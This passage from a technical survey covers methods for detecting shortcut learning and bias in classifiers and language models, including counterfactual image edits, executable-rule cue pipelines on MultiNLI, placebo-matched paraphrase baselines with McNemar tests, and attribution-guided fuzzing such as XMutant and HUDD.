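The generator in the study changes an image in small steps that make the classifier more likely to give the other answer. It makes each change through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which keeps the result close to real photos. To avoid meaningless noise, it uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide the changes instead of the classifier itself. It also limits each result to changing a single feature, and blocks features it has already changed so that the next result has to change a different one.

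Someone then has to decide which results still have their original label. This is the job of a validator, which can be a person, a program or another model. The study calls the share of results whose correct label really changed the feedback accuracy:

feedback accuracy = results with a new correct label / all results

If the generator turns 100 "not smiling" predictions into "smiling" and the validator finds that 70 of the people are still not smiling, the feedback accuracy is 30%. A low value means that the classifier's prediction often changes when the true label does not.

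Meeting these requirements takes a lot of computation and review. Delzer and Bender had to train a diffusion model for each dataset, and their approach needed more computing power than any other in their comparison. They generated four results per image, so a dataset of 1,000 images gave the validator 4,000 to judge. Their validator was a model trained on balanced data, but a tester who had such a model would have little need to fix the original one, so in practice an expert would have to judge the results. Classifiers with many classes are even harder to test this way, because the generator handles one change of class at a time.

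When Delzer and Bender retrained classifiers on the generated images that had kept their original label, accuracy averaged over the groups improved in eight of nine cases. Accuracy stayed at 75.4% in the exception, a set of microscope images whose colour depended on the hospital.

### From written rules to verified edits

For text, a short program can often check whether a cue is present, without outlines or an image generator. Ravuru and Srivastava built an automatic pipeline on this idea and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI. It has four steps:

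1. **Propose cues.** A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as an executable rule, such as "the hypothesis contains 'no', 'never' or a similar word".
2. **Check the correlations.** A statistical test determines which rules correlate with a label, and a second test on held-out data confirms them.
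3. **Screen on conflicting examples.** The pipeline checks whether the classifier chooses the cue's label too often when that label is wrong.
4. **Edit the cue out.** A language model rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and the pipeline measures how the classifier's output changes.

In the first step, a language model generates the candidates from the data, without using attributions, so they depend on what it identifies there and not on how the classifier behaves. A tester who has found a suspicious word in a heatmap could write it as a rule and start at the second step.

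In the first step, the language model GPT-4o proposed 625 rules for MultiNLI. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Removing broken and duplicate rules left 172.

The second step tests each rule against each of the three labels, which makes 516 combinations. Some would pass by chance, so the pipeline corrects for the number of tests and repeats them on the 30% of examples it has held out. It measures the strength of a correlation with the odds ratio:

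odds ratio = (odds that the cue is present, given the label) / (odds that it is present, given any other label)

Negation words appear in the hypothesis of 31.6% of contradictions and, going by the published figures, about 14% of other pairs. This gives an odds ratio of 2.86, where 1 means no correlation. The pipeline discards combinations with an odds ratio below 1.5, as well as rules that are nearly always true for a label or predict it poorly. From the rest, it keeps ten rules that differ from each other.

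In the third step, the conflicting examples for the negation rule are pairs with a word such as "never" that are not contradictions. For each rule, the pipeline calculates

P(model predicts the cue's label | cue present, correct label is different)

and compares this with how often the model predicts the label when the cue is absent. All ten rules passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa. As with the tag and the contrast, however, something that tends to accompany the cue could be responsible.

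In the fourth step, GPT-4o rewrites an example and a program checks that the rule no longer applies. Qwen3-32B then works out the label of the new text without seeing the original. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. In one case, the premise stated that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis denied this because "no one" knew the style. The edited hypothesis instead called the style "unknown", which removed the negation words but kept the contradiction.

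For each accepted edit, the pipeline calculates the paired shift:

shift = p(label | edited) − p(label | original)

Here p is the probability the classifier gives the cue's label. If p falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the shift is −0.10, or −10 percentage points. The pipeline confirms a shortcut if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from a dataset of online comments. The correct label was unchanged in 94. In the other six, the meaning had usually become weaker, for example because "never" had turned into "rarely". Five of those six were among the 50 MultiNLI edits, so up to a tenth of the MultiNLI edits may have lowered the probability for a legitimate reason.

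### What the edits confirmed

The edits confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For each model, the results were the same in all three training runs.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average shift for BERT (points) | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
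| Shared words make up over 40% of all different words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT only |
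| "Is", "there" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT only |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, with the same correlations, and were tested on the same edits. Removing three of the cues had a clear effect on BERT, but the average effect on RoBERTa was below 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a particular model uses it, even if the model makes more errors on examples that conflict with it.

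The edited examples already had the label that the cue pointed to, so awkward wording alone could have lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct answer, even if it used no shortcut. The contrast with RoBERTa makes this less likely, because awkward wording would probably have affected RoBERTa too, unless it copes better with such wording.

The results for the last rule in the table don't settle whether BERT uses this cue. The rule has the highest odds ratio and neither model passed the test, which Ravuru and Srivastava treat as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance. But BERT's shift of −7.4 points is larger than two of the confirmed shifts, and with only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

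The individual shifts are also upper limits, because when several cues occur in the same example, the pipeline removes them together and the shift reflects their combined effect. The negation cues overlap particularly often. In the dataset of online comments, used for toxic language detection, all ten rules passed when the pipeline removed cues together. When it removed one cue at a time, a rule about interjections no longer passed for BERT.

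Results on HANS give some independent support for the confirmed shortcuts. When the researchers retrained BERT to rely less on these shortcuts, its accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.58 points, from 52.41% to 64.99%. RoBERTa started at 74.48% and gained 4.08 points.

### Correlations that the edits did not confirm

The gap between correlation and reliance was clearest for film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the pipeline on two sets of reviews, IMDB and SST-2, with a BERT model for each. The rules it selected concerned words such as "excellent" and "terrible" and had average odds ratios of about 5. Eight rules on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average shifts were −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 points on SST-2.

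The researchers had expected this because such words express the sentiment the model has to detect. They also suggest that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, but the experiment does not establish this. A positive review without "excellent" is still positive, and its other words may be enough to keep the model confident. The result, which comes from a single training run, shows only that the predictions did not depend on the listed words when the rest of the review expressed the same sentiment.

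The researchers also applied the first two steps without a model to test, using RewardBench2, a collection of language model answers in which one answer to each question is marked as better. Developers use it to evaluate reward models, which score language models' answers during training. In one part of the collection, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.39). A reward model could learn to penalise length from such data. To find out whether a particular one does, a tester would have to shorten long answers without changing their quality and compare the scores.

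Executable rules also limit which cues the pipeline can find. They work well for words, lengths and formatting, and unlike simple word counts, they can compare two sentences. But a one-line program cannot reliably recognise a writing style or a topic. A person or a language model has to judge whether such a cue is present, and that judgment can be wrong. In a comparison on ten simple patterns, Qwen3-32B's judgments matched those of exact programs 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% when a pattern combined several conditions.

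## Separating a shortcut from general sensitivity to edits

Ravuru and Srivastava treat a shortcut as confirmed when editing out a cue shifts a classifier's output far enough. But no edit changes only the cue. Swapping "he" for "she" in a patient's history also changes the wording, and pasting a tag onto an X-ray also covers some pixels and adds sharp edges. A model that reacts to almost any change will react to these edits too, even if it doesn't use gender or tags.

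### The compound-treatment argument

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data. Suppose a tester wants to know how a patient's gender affects a language model's diagnosis. The model receives only text, so the tester has to express gender in words, for example by changing the pronouns, replacing "male" with "female", or adding a sentence. If these edits affect the output differently, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Each edit is a compound treatment because it combines a change in gender with a particular wording.

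Causal inference offers three remedies. A tester can define the edit so precisely that the remaining versions have the same effect, try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or estimate the average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third remedy by measuring how much the model's output changes after a harmless rewording, then checking whether editing the cue changes the output more.

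The main example uses 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender matters clinically. Swapping all the gendered words in each question led a language model with 8 billion parameters to change its answer to 14.9% of the questions (about 137). When one randomly chosen sentence in each question was paraphrased instead, the model changed its answer to 14.1% (about 130). Without the paraphrases, a tester might have concluded that the patient's gender alters the model's answer to one question in seven.

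The difference between the two rates is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but gender may still have an effect. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points, so gender swaps could plausibly cause about 3 points more flips than paraphrases. A larger model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases, a significant difference (p = 0.038). Gender seems to affect that model's answers, but the excess over paraphrases is 1.4 points, about a fifth of the raw flip rate.

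### Matching the size of the edit

A placebo edit has to be about as large as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% to 60% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in 100 patient descriptions. As the share rose, the proportion of changed answers to one question went from 6% to 14%. Mismatched sizes would therefore make a small gender edit look harmless next to a heavy paraphrase, or a long rewrite look influential next to a light one.

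They therefore measure what fraction of tokens the edit to the cue changes, and instruct a language model to paraphrase the original text so that the same fraction changes. A program checks the result, and the language model gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of this target. If it never does, they keep the closest attempt that does not exceed the target. For one patient, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

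### Comparing the two edits on each example

Counting flips discards information. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same, although the output has clearly moved. Yang and colleagues also compare the probabilities directly, using measures of how different two distributions are, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each example, they calculate

difference = D(original, cue edited) − D(original, placebo)

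where D is the divergence between the model's outputs on the two texts. In the case above, the first divergence is about 0.021. If the placebo lowers the probability only to 0.93, the second is about 0.001, which leaves a difference of 0.020. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference over all examples is above zero. In simulations, this test detected moderate effects that flip counts almost always missed. It needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

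Two checks indicate that the method is neither too strict nor too lenient. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than after paraphrases. When they instead raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question, the effect was not significant on four of the five measures and was borderline on the fifth (p = 0.046).

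### Medical triage and occupations

Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a study which had reported that gender and writing style influence language models' medical advice. It uses 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need to visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added uncertain phrases such as "I think" or colourful language such as exclamations.

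Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures gave 120 tests. Only five were significant compared with matched paraphrases. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, but they covered only two of the questions, so they amount to two findings, not five independent ones. Even these may be slightly inflated, because some colourful rewrites were so long that the matched paraphrases changed fewer tokens.

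A common alternative is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and check whether an edit changes the answers more than random variation does. In MedPerturb, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model passed this test, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the gap. Still, repeated sampling measures only the randomness in the model's answers, not its sensitivity to wording.

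The method did confirm a gender bias in occupation classification. Yang and colleagues gave two models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked which occupation the person had. Because they expected the answers to shift in a particular direction, they estimated how far each gender swap moved the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.6. This result was highly statistically significant, yet gender swaps changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. That model usually gave one occupation such a high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed its answer.

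### Flips in each direction

If the output is a yes-or-no decision, testers can look for direction with McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips each way. Suppose a model decides whether each of 919 male patients should go to hospital, and a tester makes a female version of each description. The decision differs for 137 patients. Let b be the number sent to hospital only in the female version, and c the number sent only in the male version. The test statistic is

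(b − c)² / (b + c)

Patients who get the same decision in both versions do not affect the statistic. If gender and its wording had no directional effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

| Flips (b and c) | Statistic | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 69 and 68 | 1²/137 = 0.007 | 93% |
| 80 and 57 | 23²/137 = 3.86 | 5% |
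| 90 and 47 | 43²/137 = 13.5 | 0.02% |

The flip rate is 14.9% in all three rows. A split of 90 to 47 is strong evidence that the flips favor one direction, while a split of 69 to 68 shows no direction.

An edit can have an effect even when the flips split evenly between the two directions. The model might send more women to hospital for one condition and more men for another, so that the flips cancel out. A test of size, such as the divergence test, can detect this if the changes are larger than those after a placebo. But a test of size can miss a cue that consistently pushes the output in one direction if the push is no larger than the typical effect of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues found a possible case in DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decision scenarios. Changing the person described from white to Black raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, twice the shift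 in the biographies. This shift was not significant compared with paraphrases on any of their five measures, but all five ignore whether the output moves towards "yes" or "no". The result leaves open whether the model has a consistent racial bias.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to look for unexpected influences on language models' decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. For each suspected cue, a language model wrote one version of an application that made the cue prominent and another that removed it. Over 2,500 loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value below one in a million. By McNemar's formula, that corresponds to the decision changing in their favour in roughly 220 cases and against them in roughly 130.

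### Wording that pushes one way

Random flips cancel in McNemar's test, but the effects of wording cancel only if they have no consistent direction. Suppose a language model wrote the 919 female versions and also tidied up the text, and the model under test sends more patients to hospital when a description is well written. The flips could then split 90 to 47 even if gender had no influence. A placebo edit, in which the same language model rewrites each description without changing the gender, can reveal this. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

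| Edit | Hospital only after the edit | Hospital only before the edit | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender changed | 90 | 47 | 13.5 |
| Placebo, no consistent push | 66 | 64 | 0.03 |
| Placebo, consistent push | 87 | 43 | 14.9 |

The first placebo result would support an effect of gender. The second would suggest that the rewriting explains most or all of the imbalance.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated in *RATE* that unintended edits can change a reward model's score. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for a penalty on opening vowels.

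To correct for this, they rewrite the text twice, first to remove the cue and then to restore it, and compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original. Both rewrites are free of typos, and in this example both scored −5.6, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared. Over the whole experiment, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from one rewrite drifted away from zero. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are equally likely in both directions and that they add to the score separately from the cue. If removing a cue tends to make a sentence clumsy and restoring it makes the sentence fluent again, the bias remains.

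A simpler precaution is to edit in both directions, as Yang and colleagues did when they changed equal numbers of biographies from male to female and from female to male. If the edits have the same side effect in both groups, it helps each gender equally often and cancels out. The side effect would not have cancelled out in the film reviews, because only reviews starting with a vowel had typos.

Testers can also reject edits that visibly change something else. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check the edits for each suspected cue, which removed 42% of the cues. The remaining cues included several versions of gender, some that changed pronouns and others that changed first names. Every significant gender effect favoured women, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one particular wording. But the researchers caution that the direction could still reflect something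 else in the applications, such as a link between female names and certain occupations.

### Testing many suspected cues

Testing many cues produces some false alarms by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, usually 5%, by the number of tests, so each of 100 cues would need a p-value below 0.0005. The split of 90 to 47 has a p-value of about 0.0002, so it would pass with 100 cues but fail with 500, where the threshold is 0.0001. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses more weak effects.

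The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cues. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th of m values with 0.05 × k/m, and flags every cue up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four cues are flagged. Bonferroni would use 0.01 for all five and flag only the first. Ravuru and Srivastava use Benjamini–Hochberg to shortlist correlations in the data, which suits a stage where later tests can remove mistakes. Bonferroni is safer when a developer will act on each finding directly.

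Neither correction helps if the tester counts only the cues that looked promising. Someone who reads 200 heatmaps, notices one odd word and tests it on the same 200 examples has in effect searched through many words. As with slices, the tester should look for suspected cues in one set of examples and test them on another. Arcuschin and colleagues used 30 applications per task to generate suspected cues and tested them on 766 to 2,500. The language model that generated the cues was not given the decisions, so it could not pick cues that happened to match random variation in them.

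Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one also produces false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to stop early to save computation, so they set much stricter thresholds for early checks. For a single cue tested at the 5% level, their formula requires a p-value below about 0.0001 after a quarter of the data. Stopping early and dropping cues that were unlikely to reach significance saved about a third of the computation.

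### Placebo edits for images

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested a COVID-19 classifier that seemed to rely on laterality markers, the letters that show left or right on an X-ray. They swapped the markers between positive and negative images and, as a placebo edit, swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect.

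The position of a patch matters as well as its size. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) blacked out parts of 452 X-rays in which radiologists had marked a finding, such as pneumonia. They hid either the finding or an equally large area elsewhere, which was in a far corner or at a comparable position in the body, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

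| Model | Finding hidden | Corner hidden | Comparable position hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |

For Qwen3-VL-32B, moving the placebo from the corner to the comparable position roughly halves the measured effect of hiding the finding, from 7.7 to 4.0 percentage points. A corner is an easy comparison because it often contains little that any model would use. However, the comparable position can contain real evidence. Hiding that position had the largest effect for oedema, a build-up of fluid that often affects both lungs, changing between a third and 58% of these models' correct answers.

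The researchers also replaced the whole X-ray with one from another patient. A swap with a patient who has the same label is the placebo, and a swap with a patient who has the opposite label tests whether the model follows the finding. Gemma-4-26B changed 22.3% of its correct answers after same-label swaps and 53.6% after opposite-label swaps. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 13.6% and 15.0%, so its changes showed no clear link to the finding.

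For a hospital tag, the right placebo depends on which other explanation the tester wants to rule out. Pasting a grey square of the same size into the same corner tests whether the model reacts to any obstruction there. Pasting meaningless white letters tests whether it reacts to this tag or to any text. If the letters have the same effect as the tag, the model may still be using a shortcut, but the cue is broader than the tester thought.

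Edits made with image generators need a different placebo because the generator can alter the whole picture. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used one to add diseases to normal chest X-rays. When the requested disease was not an enlarged heart, one still appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most diseases, and in 92% of those for oedema. If a classifier's pneumonia score rises after such an edit, the enlarged heart could be responsible. The researchers also acknowledge that the generator may make changes that people cannot see.

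One suitable placebo is to run the image through the generator without requesting a change. According to *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), a sound generator should then return the original image. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the result and the original, and how well the generator restores an image after making a change and reversing it. *PRISM* (2025) includes a similar reconstruction step to check that details needed for classification survive. A tester can then compare the edited image with the regenerated one instead of the original, so that both contain the generator's marks. This comparison would not control for the enlarged hearts, which appeared only when the researchers requested a disease.

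### When a placebo changes the meaning

The main objection to paraphrase baselines is that a paraphrase may change the meaning. Yang and colleagues accept that even a small rewording of a medical description can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. The model would then be right to change its answer, and the baseline would be too high. This makes the test conservative, so a significant result is still convincing, but a null result means only that the test could not distinguish the effect from that of paraphrasing.

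How serious this is depends on the size of the edit. Replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" barely changes a description, and 98% of the paraphrases for the gender edits met their small targets. Gender also had no significant effect when the placebo was a fixed, irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. The null results for gender are therefore fairly robust, although 100 descriptions are too few to rule out small effects.

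The null results for writing style are weaker, and neither placebo settles whether style matters. To match a long colourful rewrite of the patient with the ache, the paraphrase added new medical details, namely that the pain was more of an ache than a sharp stab and that the affected side was unpredictable. Colourful and uncertain language both had many significant effects compared with the fixed sentence, but that sentence was much shorter than the rewrites.

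Evidence that models are sensitive to paraphrases has the same weakness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions that models answer consistently falls with each added paraphrase. That share cannot rise as paraphrases are added, so the size of the fall matters more than the fact that it occurs. Some of the fall could also come from paraphrases that change a question's meaning.

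Testers can reduce the problem by having a validator check the placebo edits as carefully as the cue edits. Using more than one kind of placebo also helps. If the cue edit has a larger effect than both a matched paraphrase and an irrelevant sentence, the difference is harder to attribute to a flaw in either placebo.

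## Using attributions to steer automated test generation

Unlike the edits in the last two sections, fuzzing does not need to start from a suspected cue. A fuzzer is a program that changes an input slightly, runs the system on it, and repeats until the system fails or time runs out. Attributions can speed up the search by directing the changes to parts of the input that seem to matter to the model. Someone still has to interpret the failures, because a model can fail on a changed input without using a shortcut.

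### Fuzzing and valid inputs

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the basic fuzzing loop for neural networks. The fuzzer picks a starting input, called a seed, changes it within permitted limits, runs the network and records any failure. If the changed input activates a neuron that no earlier input activated, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. This rule does not indicate which part of the input to change next.

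A crash in ordinary software is a failure whatever the input, but a classifier's answer is a failure only if it differs from the correct label. Fuzzers normally give a changed input the same label as its seed. That label is wrong if the change makes the input meaningless or turns it into a valid example of another class. For example, if a fuzzer closes up the left side of a handwritten 3, the result is an 8, and a classifier that answers "8" is right. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, therefore compares test generators by how well they preserve meaning, as well as by how they change inputs and what feedback guides them.

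### How XMutant works

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used attributions to guide a fuzzer on three systems: a classifier of film reviews, a classifier of handwritten digits, and a network that keeps a simulated car in its lane. XMutant changes a simplified description of the input instead of its pixels. The description consists of the words of a review, the control points that define the curves of a digit's strokes, or the control points that define a road's centre line.

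For digits, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image. If the answer is wrong, save the image as a failure and stop.
2. Convert the digit into curves and compute a heatmap for the classifier's answer.
3. Group the pixels around the control points and give each point a weight.
4. Pick a control point at random, with a higher chance for points with larger weights.
5. Move the point towards the highlighted part of its group, turn the curves back into an image, and return to step 1.

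The weight in step 3 is

weight of a control point = sum of Hᵢ / max(1, dᵢ)

where Hᵢ is the heatmap value of pixel i in the point's group and dᵢ is its distance from the point. Highlighted pixels close to the point therefore count most. The target in step 5 is the average position of the group's pixels, weighted by their heatmap values. If a group had only two pixels, at horizontal positions 10 and 14 with values of 0.2 and 0.6, the target would be at position 13.

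For reviews, XMutant picks a word with a high attribution and either replaces it with a synonym or adds a synonym after it, for example turning "promptly" into "promptly and quickly". For roads, it computes a heatmap for every frame from the car's camera and favours sections where the heatmap changes a lot from one frame to the next, which earlier work had linked to poor driving.

### What the heatmaps contributed

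The researchers compared XMutant with DeepJanus, an existing generator that makes the same kinds of changes at random. They started with 1,977 digits that the classifier got right. The table shows the share that the classifier got wrong after a given number of rounds, with XMutant using SmoothGrad heatmaps.

| Which point to move | Direction | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
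|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (DeepJanus) | Random | 6% | 15% | 43% | 70% |
| Chosen from heatmap | Random | 11% | 24% | 55% | 78% |
| Chosen from heatmap | Towards highlighted area | 44% | 77% | 96% | 99% |

Using the heatmap to choose the point helped a little, but most of the gain came from using it to choose the direction. Some or all of that gain may have come from moving points consistently, rather than from the heatmap identifying a weakness, because random moves partly cancel out. After 16 equal steps in random directions, a point is typically about 4 steps from where it started, compared with 16 if every step goes the same way. The study did not test steady moves in directions unrelated to the heatmap, which would show how much of the gain came from consistency alone. It also did not test changes to the least highlighted parts of the digit.

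On reviews, random changes caused errors in 32% of cases after 100 rounds, while XMutant caused errors in 56% with SmoothGrad and 76% with either LIME or Integrated Gradients. The last two methods distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, so XMutant could add synonyms only to the opposing words.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless advise against LIME for this purpose because it runs the model many times for each explanation. With the other attribution methods, XMutant found failures faster than random changes did, even counting the time spent on heatmaps. In the driving task, heatmaps added relatively little to the running time because the simulation took up most of it.

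### Driving tests that vary between runs

Only the driving task included a comparison with low attribution, which tested the direction of the change. After choosing a section of road, XMutant shifted its control point towards the side of the lane with more attribution, the side with less, or a random side. The table shows the share of the 55 roads that the car had driven off after ten rounds. With DeepJanus, the share was 51%.

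| Attribution method | Side with more attribution | Side with less attribution | Random side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 60% | 65% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 75% | 87% | 75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 58% | 65% | 64% |

Using heatmaps to choose the section seems to have helped, but using them to choose the side did not. With two of the three methods, the side with less attribution produced more failures. The gap between XMutant and DeepJanus, which makes random changes, had narrowed after 30 rounds, with failures on 87% to 95% of roads for XMutant and 84% for DeepJanus. Across all three tasks, 4 of 21 versions of XMutant did not find failures significantly faster than DeepJanus, and all four were in the driving task.

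The researchers suggest that the direction mattered little because small uncertainties build up during a drive, and the car may behave differently when it drives the same road twice. This variation also makes the failures harder to interpret. If the car had a 5% chance of leaving any road on any run, whatever the fuzzer changed, it would fail at least once in 30 runs on 79% of roads. A tester should therefore drive both the original road and the changed one several times before blaming the change for a failure.

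### How many of the failures were real

Chen and colleagues asked ten people to identify the digit in images that the classifier had misclassified. Of the images XMutant produced after 300 or more rounds, people recognised about 90% as digits, but only about 70% as the original digit. Both percentages were lower for DeepJanus and fell with more rounds. If the 70% figure held for all of XMutant's failures, the 99% in the table above would fall to about 69%.

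An automatic validator accepted about 95% of XMutant's images, but it only tests whether an image resembles ordinary handwritten digits, so it can accept a 3 that has been changed into a clear 8. For reviews, a language model judged at least 89% of the changed texts to be meaningful and at least 75% to have kept their label. The only checks on roads were geometric, such as whether a road crossed itself.

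### Grouping failures by cause

A fuzzer can produce hundreds of failures with only a few causes. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, which clusters heatmaps as spectral relevance analysis does, but only for images that the network gets wrong. Its heatmaps show how much each neuron in an internal layer contributed to the output, and HUDD uses the layer that gives the tightest groups. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and identifies what they have in common.

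One experiment applied HUDD to a network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze. HUDD sorted the network's 5,371 errors into 16 groups, so someone checking five images per group would need to view only 1.5% of them. In some groups, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the gaze was close to the border between two classes, such as "top centre" and "top right". One group contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class.

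To check the groups, the researchers used the settings of the simulator that had generated the images. They listed settings likely to cause errors and counted a group as explained if its images had similar values for one of these settings and those values were close to a risky one. Such a match makes the setting a plausible cause of the errors but does not prove that it caused them. By this measure, 87% of groups were explained for gaze, 88% for head position and 57% for drowsiness.

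HUDD can also search a pool of unlabelled images and select those whose heatmaps are closest to the failure groups, so that people label only these. Retraining on the selected images gave accuracy 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the best alternative that did not select images this way.

Heatmaps are not always the best basis for grouping failures. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, proposed SAFE, which describes each failing image with features from a general-purpose image network, so it works on models whose internals are not accessible. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, later compared 99 ways to group failures, using planted causes such as blur, darkness or a mask over the mouth. They measured each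 group's purity, the share of its images that had the group's most common planted cause. Median purity was 80% with general-purpose features and 65% for a set of methods that included those using heatmaps.

The researchers' explanation is that a heatmap shows where the network found its evidence, while blur affects every pixel. Two blurred faces with shadows in different places can produce different heatmaps and end up in different groups. But the comparison favoured general-purpose features, because 24 of the 29 combinations of cause and network involved noise, blur, darkness or scaling. A hospital tag is more like the mask, since both cover a small area. General-purpose features also group images that look alike, whether or not the model used what those images have in common.

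*CAFD* (2026) still uses this approach, estimating how many distinct faults a network has by grouping its errors with general-purpose features. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) goes further by using a model of images and text to name the concepts involved. For a network that misclassified trucks, the concepts it named were "wheels" and "text", although this finding rested largely on eight images.

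### From a group of failures to a tested condition

An engineer can misread what a group has in common, so Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, used HUDD's groups to generate new tests. Their method, SEDE, runs three searches with an image simulator for each group:

1. The first looks for varied images whose heatmaps fall within the group.
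2. The second looks for similar images that also make the network fail.
3. The third looks for an image as close as possible to each failing one that the network gets right.

A program then learns rules that separate the failing images from the correct ones, such as "the head is turned by more than 50 degrees". The close pairs help exclude coincidences. If the people in both the failing images and their correct counterparts all have blue eyes, eye colour cannot explain the failures.

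The researchers tested each rule on 500 new images that matched it. For 25 of 26 groups, accuracy was significantly lower than on random images. One head-position network was right on 87.0% of random images, but on 6.2% to 79.8% of those that matched a rule. SEDE left out five other groups because it could not generate suitable images for them. In one case, the likely cause was jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. The three searches took about 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

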